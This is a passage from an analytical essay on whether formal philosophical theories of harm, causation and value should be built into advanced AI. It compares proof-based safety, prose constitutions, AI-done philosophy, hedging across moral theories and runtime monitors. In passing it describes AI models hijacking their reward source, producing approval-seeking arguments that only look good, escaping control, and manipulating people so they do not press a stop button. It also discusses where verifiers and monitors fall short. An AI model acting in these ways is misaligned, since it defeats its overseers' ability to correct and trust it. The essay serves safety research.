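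The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, which isn't true of most real environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. The 2024 and 2025 theorems show that someone could extract a model of the world from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model when it plans.

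Even so, they establish something that Savage's theorem doesn't, since the probabilities Savage derived from an agent's choices may have nothing to do with the real world. Richens and colleagues note that one might be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem requires the agent to succeed, which it can't do reliably without information about how its environment works. But in both theorems somebody else supplies the goals, so neither gives us reason to expect a capable agent to have a stable utility function of its own.

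## Should formal philosophy be built into advanced AI?

A capable agent must have learned a good deal about how its environment works, but that knowledge doesn't determine what it should aim for or how it should treat people. Developers have to get those standards elsewhere. Formal theories are one possible source, but their history gives a reason to be wary of them.

### The argument from the record

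The argument runs as follows:

1. To act well in unfamiliar situations, an advanced AI needs standards for belief, choice, causation, harm and whose interests count.
2. Most formal theories of such concepts turned out to be wrong, at least outside some range, and their authors rarely knew this when they published.
3. An AI with a theory built in acts on the theory's errors, and if it searches for plans that score well, it will tend to find them.
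4. Some of the resulting damage would be permanent.
5. So developers should not build in such a theory unless they know where it fails or can correct it later.

Risk accumulates when a design is safe only if several components are all adequate. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a 0.7 chance of being adequate. The chance that all six are adequate is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. If each has a 0.99 chance, it is about 0.94. The 0.7 is made up for illustration. I didn't use the 26% of the nineteen theories counted earlier that held unchanged, because a theory can fail that test and still be good enough for a particular design.

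The components probably aren't independent, since the same people may write all of them. Suppose it is equally likely that every component has a 0.9 chance of being adequate or that every component has a 0.5 chance. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that all six are adequate rises to about 0.27. If either all six were adequate or none were, it would be 0.7. For backups, where only one has to work, correlation lowers the chance of success. With three independent safeguards that each work with probability 0.7, at least one works with probability 0.97. If a shared flaw means they always fail together, that probability is only 0.7.

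The argument is open to several objections. Many useful systems need no theory of harm or of group preference. Theories with narrow purposes have mostly held up. Some failures concern cases that may never arise, such as games with infinite expected value. Most importantly, the argument shows only that building in a theory is risky, and developers also need to know whether the alternatives are safer.

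### Proving that a system is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for formal specifications. They propose surrounding an AI with three components. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would bring about. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only if they pass.

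Proponents' best argument for building formal philosophy into AI is a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone gives much less confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A written specification also lets regulators and the public see and challenge a developer's assumptions.

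A proof that a plan is safe is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

The specification is even harder to write, because a rule such as "Never cause harm to a human" requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Joseph Halpern, cite definitions by Halpern, Pearl and Beckers as candidates, but counterexamples keep forcing people to revise those definitions. In the case of the gang that shoots a victim on its leader's orders, only the leader is a cause of the death under Halpern's 2015 definition. A robot that always obeyed its owner could therefore take part in such a shooting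 on its owner's orders and still provably satisfy "never cause a death".

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague, and that easily measured substitutes for it tend to stop matching it when a system optimises for them. They reply that most other approaches also have to specify what the AI should do. AI could help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

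Other results suggest that this approach works best on narrow properties. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal verification for AI agents' plans. When software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often don't preserve the original meaning, so a proof may give false assurance. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy, once behaviours are complex enough. A developer can still refuse to run anything that lacks a proof, but the system will then turn down some safe actions.

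*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its priorities and gives a good example of where that approach may reach its limit. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. Recognising harm seems more like recognising one's mother, in that people can do it without being able to write down how.

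The main programme to build such systems has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to fund a specialised AI to use the programme's tools. His successor, Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity.

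Secure software is a sensible place to start, because people largely agree on what it must not do. In an earlier American programme, a formally verified operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the proving, the specifications and assumptions are what people still have to trust. Earlier audits of verified software and Lean statements found many of the errors in those same places.

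### Values in ordinary language

Chatbot developers mostly describe the behavior they want in prose and train the model on that description. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution explains at length how Claude should act and why. It uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense and doesn't commit to a theory of ethics. It also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's Model Spec consists mostly of instructions, with an order of priority for when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

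The case for this method is that people already use words like "harm" and "honest" well without being able to define them. A model trained on billions of examples can learn the same skill, including exceptions that no theorist has written down. It wouldn't need Halpern's definition to classify the robot in the gang as sharing the blame. When a passage proves wrong, the developer can rewrite it and train the model again.

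Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *How political blinders hinder thought*, has questioned whether Anthropic's habit of giving reasons makes much difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that teaching the reasons behind a practice is very different from teaching the practice alone. Either way, the model may not learn what its developers meant to teach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system can fail to learn its intended goals even when people have specified them correctly, and that researchers have seen similar failures in existing systems. For example, a model rewarded for human approval could learn to take control of whatever produces the reward instead of doing what people want. So a developer who changes a sentence of a constitution can't be sure how the model will change.

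Prose also hides mistakes that a formal theory would expose, such as the contradiction in the informal idea of a class. A constitution could contain such conflicts, and a model would resolve them in ways its developers never chose.

People's values may also be a poor thing for an AI to learn. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They add that natural selection may have shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. One participant in *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether there is a natural concept of good for an AI to learn, holds that neither people nor language models have found one, and that our moral judgements fail badly outside ordinary experience. This is a problem for formal theories too, because philosophers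 test them against the same judgements.

### How exact does a concept have to be?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, rejects the argument that ordinary concepts are too loose, and formal ones must be perfect, because a powerful AI will exploit any gap between a concept and what we meant by it. He argues that a concept only has to withstand the optimisation that a particular AI actually applies to it. An AI that checks its plans for honesty strains the concept much less than one that tries to be as honest as possible, because maximising drives a system towards strange borderline cases.

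The amount of searching matters. Suppose, for example, that a definition of "safe" is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and that those plans always look the most attractive.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it picks an unsafe one |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The same definition is adequate for an AI that considers ten plans but useless for one that considers ten thousand. Carlsmith's claim therefore seems right, but it helps developers little unless they can tell how many plans their system considers, and that number will change as systems improve.

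Carlsmith also thinks that recognising the worst things an AI could do, such as killing people or escaping its developers' control, doesn't require subtle philosophy. Developers could first build AIs that avoid these actions, then use those AIs to help with harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a very capable AI will influence people in ways they can't follow. Developers would need to get this concept right early, since they will be talking to such AIs while they work on everything else.

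Wei Dai, who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin and has written about philosophy and AI for many years, replied in the comments on Carlsmith's essay that this understates the danger. AI might become better than people at most things while remaining weak at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. It might also appear better at philosophy than it is, because an AI that optimises for human approval can learn to produce arguments that merely look good. Dai later wrote that the AIs themselves might avert this danger by recognising their weakness and supporting a pause, but he didn't expect them to.

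Dai's scenario is plausible because developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers, like programming and mathematics, far more easily than on philosophy. Carlsmith accepts that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. They disagree mainly about whether developers can overcome this difficulty with good examples, skilled human graders and help from earlier AIs.

### Letting AI do the philosophy

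In 2013 Dai, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, set out the options for an AI that would have to deal with unsolved philosophical problems:

- Solve the problems first, and program in the answers.
- Black box: have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers, perhaps as simulations, without anyone understanding how they do philosophy.
- White box: understand how philosophy works well enough to write it as an algorithm.

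Dai found serious problems with all three approaches. Programming in the answers requires foreseeing every problem the AI will meet. A black box is hard to test, and an AI able to simulate philosophers would be dangerously powerful before it had learned anything from them. Dai considered the white box perhaps the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried to build one. But an algorithm for philosophy would itself be a formal theory of a philosophical concept, much more ambitious than any in the historical record.

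Language models are a newer kind of black box that learned to philosophise from human writing. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students. He gives 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The post describes two methods.

In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, and the best AIs then grade the next generation. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But a small bias in the first graders could grow with each round. Notes to a podcast by Forethought, the research group that published the post, mention the worry that graders would reject conclusions that seem weird to people, which could lock in something mediocre.

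The second method, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to simplicity or intuition. Developers would find out which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust it on the rest. This could expose sloppy reasoning, but it may not show which of the methods that philosophers disagree about is better. An AI that trusts judgements about particular cases and one that trusts general principles might forecast elections equally well and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

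One commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, and argued that people who reason abstractly without regular contact with reality go wrong. The history of formal theories offers a partial answer to this argument, because critics refuted most of the failed theories with proofs and examples, and AI systems are already good at finding both. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) considers the more hopeful view that philosophy is a science much like mathematics, in which case automating it might not be a special problem.

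### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

The formal theories of philosophical concepts that failed usually did so because a definition or an axiom was wrong, and seldom because someone couldn't prove a theorem. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but *Explicational statistics* (Zhao 2026) argues that AI may be much slower to master getting the definitions and axioms right.

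Zhao's example is a table of the ages of every American. There is nothing left to estimate, but someone still has to decide that the average is a good way to make "typical age" exact, and that decision is an explication in Carnap's sense. Zhao gives three reasons why AI struggles with such work:

- People often begin with a vague intuition and find out what they want only while trying out definitions.
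- The best definitions, such as that of a derivative in calculus, let people think about problems they couldn't have stated before, so by their nature they aren't in the training data.
- Choosing between definitions requires judgements about what is worth studying, and an AI may not share them.

The second reason looks the weakest, since a new proof isn't in the training data either. Zhao also used Claude to find Carnap's term for the idea, "explication", so a model can at least match a vague description to an existing concept. The first reason is more durable. An AI can check whether a definition is consistent and whether it has odd consequences, which would have been enough to catch the problem with Frege's law, but it can't settle alone whether people would accept those consequences. AI will therefore probably get good at rejecting bad definitions before it gets equally good at choosing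 the right one.

### Hedging across theories

Developers who can't tell which theory is right could use several. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord treat moral theories much like scientific hypotheses. In simple cases, an agent multiplies each theory's probability by the value the theory gives an action, then adds up the results. This stops an AI from doing something that one plausible theory regards as monstrous for a small gain according to another.

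The difficulty is that theories don't share a unit. Suppose an AI gives theory A a probability of 80% and theory B 20%:

| | Theory A | Theory B | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action X | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Action Y | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The AI chooses Y. But if B's values were divided by ten, Y would be worth only 2 and the AI would choose X. Neither theory fixes the scale, just as Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix how Ann's utility compares with Bob's. If the theories only rank actions, combining them is the problem Arrow studied, with theories in place of voters. An unlikely theory can also determine the AI's choice if it assigns enormous values.

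To avoid this, Nick Bostrom and Ord proposed a "moral parliament" in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Dai follows a similar rule in private life, giving each moral view a share of time and money and allowing trades between them. A theory with a 1% share can't take over, however high the stakes are under that theory. But someone has to decide what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and that decision affects the outcome of the bargaining.

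Hedging across several theories reduces the damage from a single bad one. It doesn't help if all the theories share an error or if the right one is missing. It also requires building in another formal theory, the rule for combining them. A looser hedge avoids some of these problems. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill favours training AI to have broadly prosocial drives and to help users reflect on their own values, instead of promoting one moral view.

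### Theories as tests

Formal theories can also be useful without controlling an AI system. Potash used the law of total probability to find unreliable answers from language models, and Leike and Hutter used the definition of AIXI to learn how a bad prior can paralyse an agent. If a theory used this way is wrong, researchers get a misleading test result, which they can question, whereas a system with the theory built in would simply act on it.

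Even disagreement between theories is useful. Developers could run all three Halpern-Pearl definitions on a plan and call in a person whenever any of them counts the AI as a cause of an injury. The two earlier versions count each shot in the gang's case as a cause, so the robot's plan would trigger a review. The same two versions would also produce false alarms, since they counted the ranch hands who voted to stay as causes of riding out, but a false alarm only takes up someone's time.

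Some of this is already practical. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, software that monitors an agent while it runs is the only kind of formal verification for agents' plans with demonstrated commercial use. Its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few, and one study found that blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a monitor might let an agent cancel a customer's flight but then block the purchase of a new one, leaving the customer without a flight.

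Tests also lose their value if developers train a model until it passes. The model then has the theory built in after all, and may have learned only to satisfy the test.

### Comparing the options

These approaches differ in whether people can correct a mistake, how much the definition has to cover, and how hard the AI will optimize against it.

| Approach | Correcting a mistake | What the definition must cover | Pressure on the definition |
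| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of a narrow property | Replace the specification | One property of one system | High, but on familiar ground |
| Proof of "no harm" | Replace it, if anyone notices the error | Nearly everything the AI does | High, because the AI looks for plans that pass |
| Values in prose | Rewrite and retrain, with uncertain results | Nearly everything the AI does | Moderate at first, and rising with ability |
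| AI philosophy | Difficult once people rely on the answers | All of philosophy | High, because the AI tries to satisfy its graders |
| Hedging | Change the probabilities or add a theory | Every theory, and how to combine them | Spread across several theories |
| Theories as tests | Drop the test | Only the cases tested | Low, unless developers train on the test |

The argument from the record is strongest against a formal definition of a concept like harm, which has to cover nearly everything and withstand a determined search for counterexamples. It is weak against a proof that a firewall blocks certain traffic, or against using a theory as a test. Values written in prose fall in between, because they have to cover as much as a definition of harm, but the developer doesn't have to get every case right in advance.

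A company could also combine these approaches by training a model on a constitution, putting a verified barrier around the model's most dangerous tools, and using formal theories to look for inconsistent answers. By the earlier arithmetic, these layers help most if they fail for different reasons, as a proof and a trained disposition probably do.

Every entry in the column on correction assumes that the AI lets people correct it. Anthropic asks for this in prose in its constitution, while Nayebi and others have tried to define it mathematically. Part of it is narrow enough to specify formally, because anyone can check whether a system stopped when someone pressed a stop button. It is much harder to check or define whether the system manipulated someone into not pressing it.
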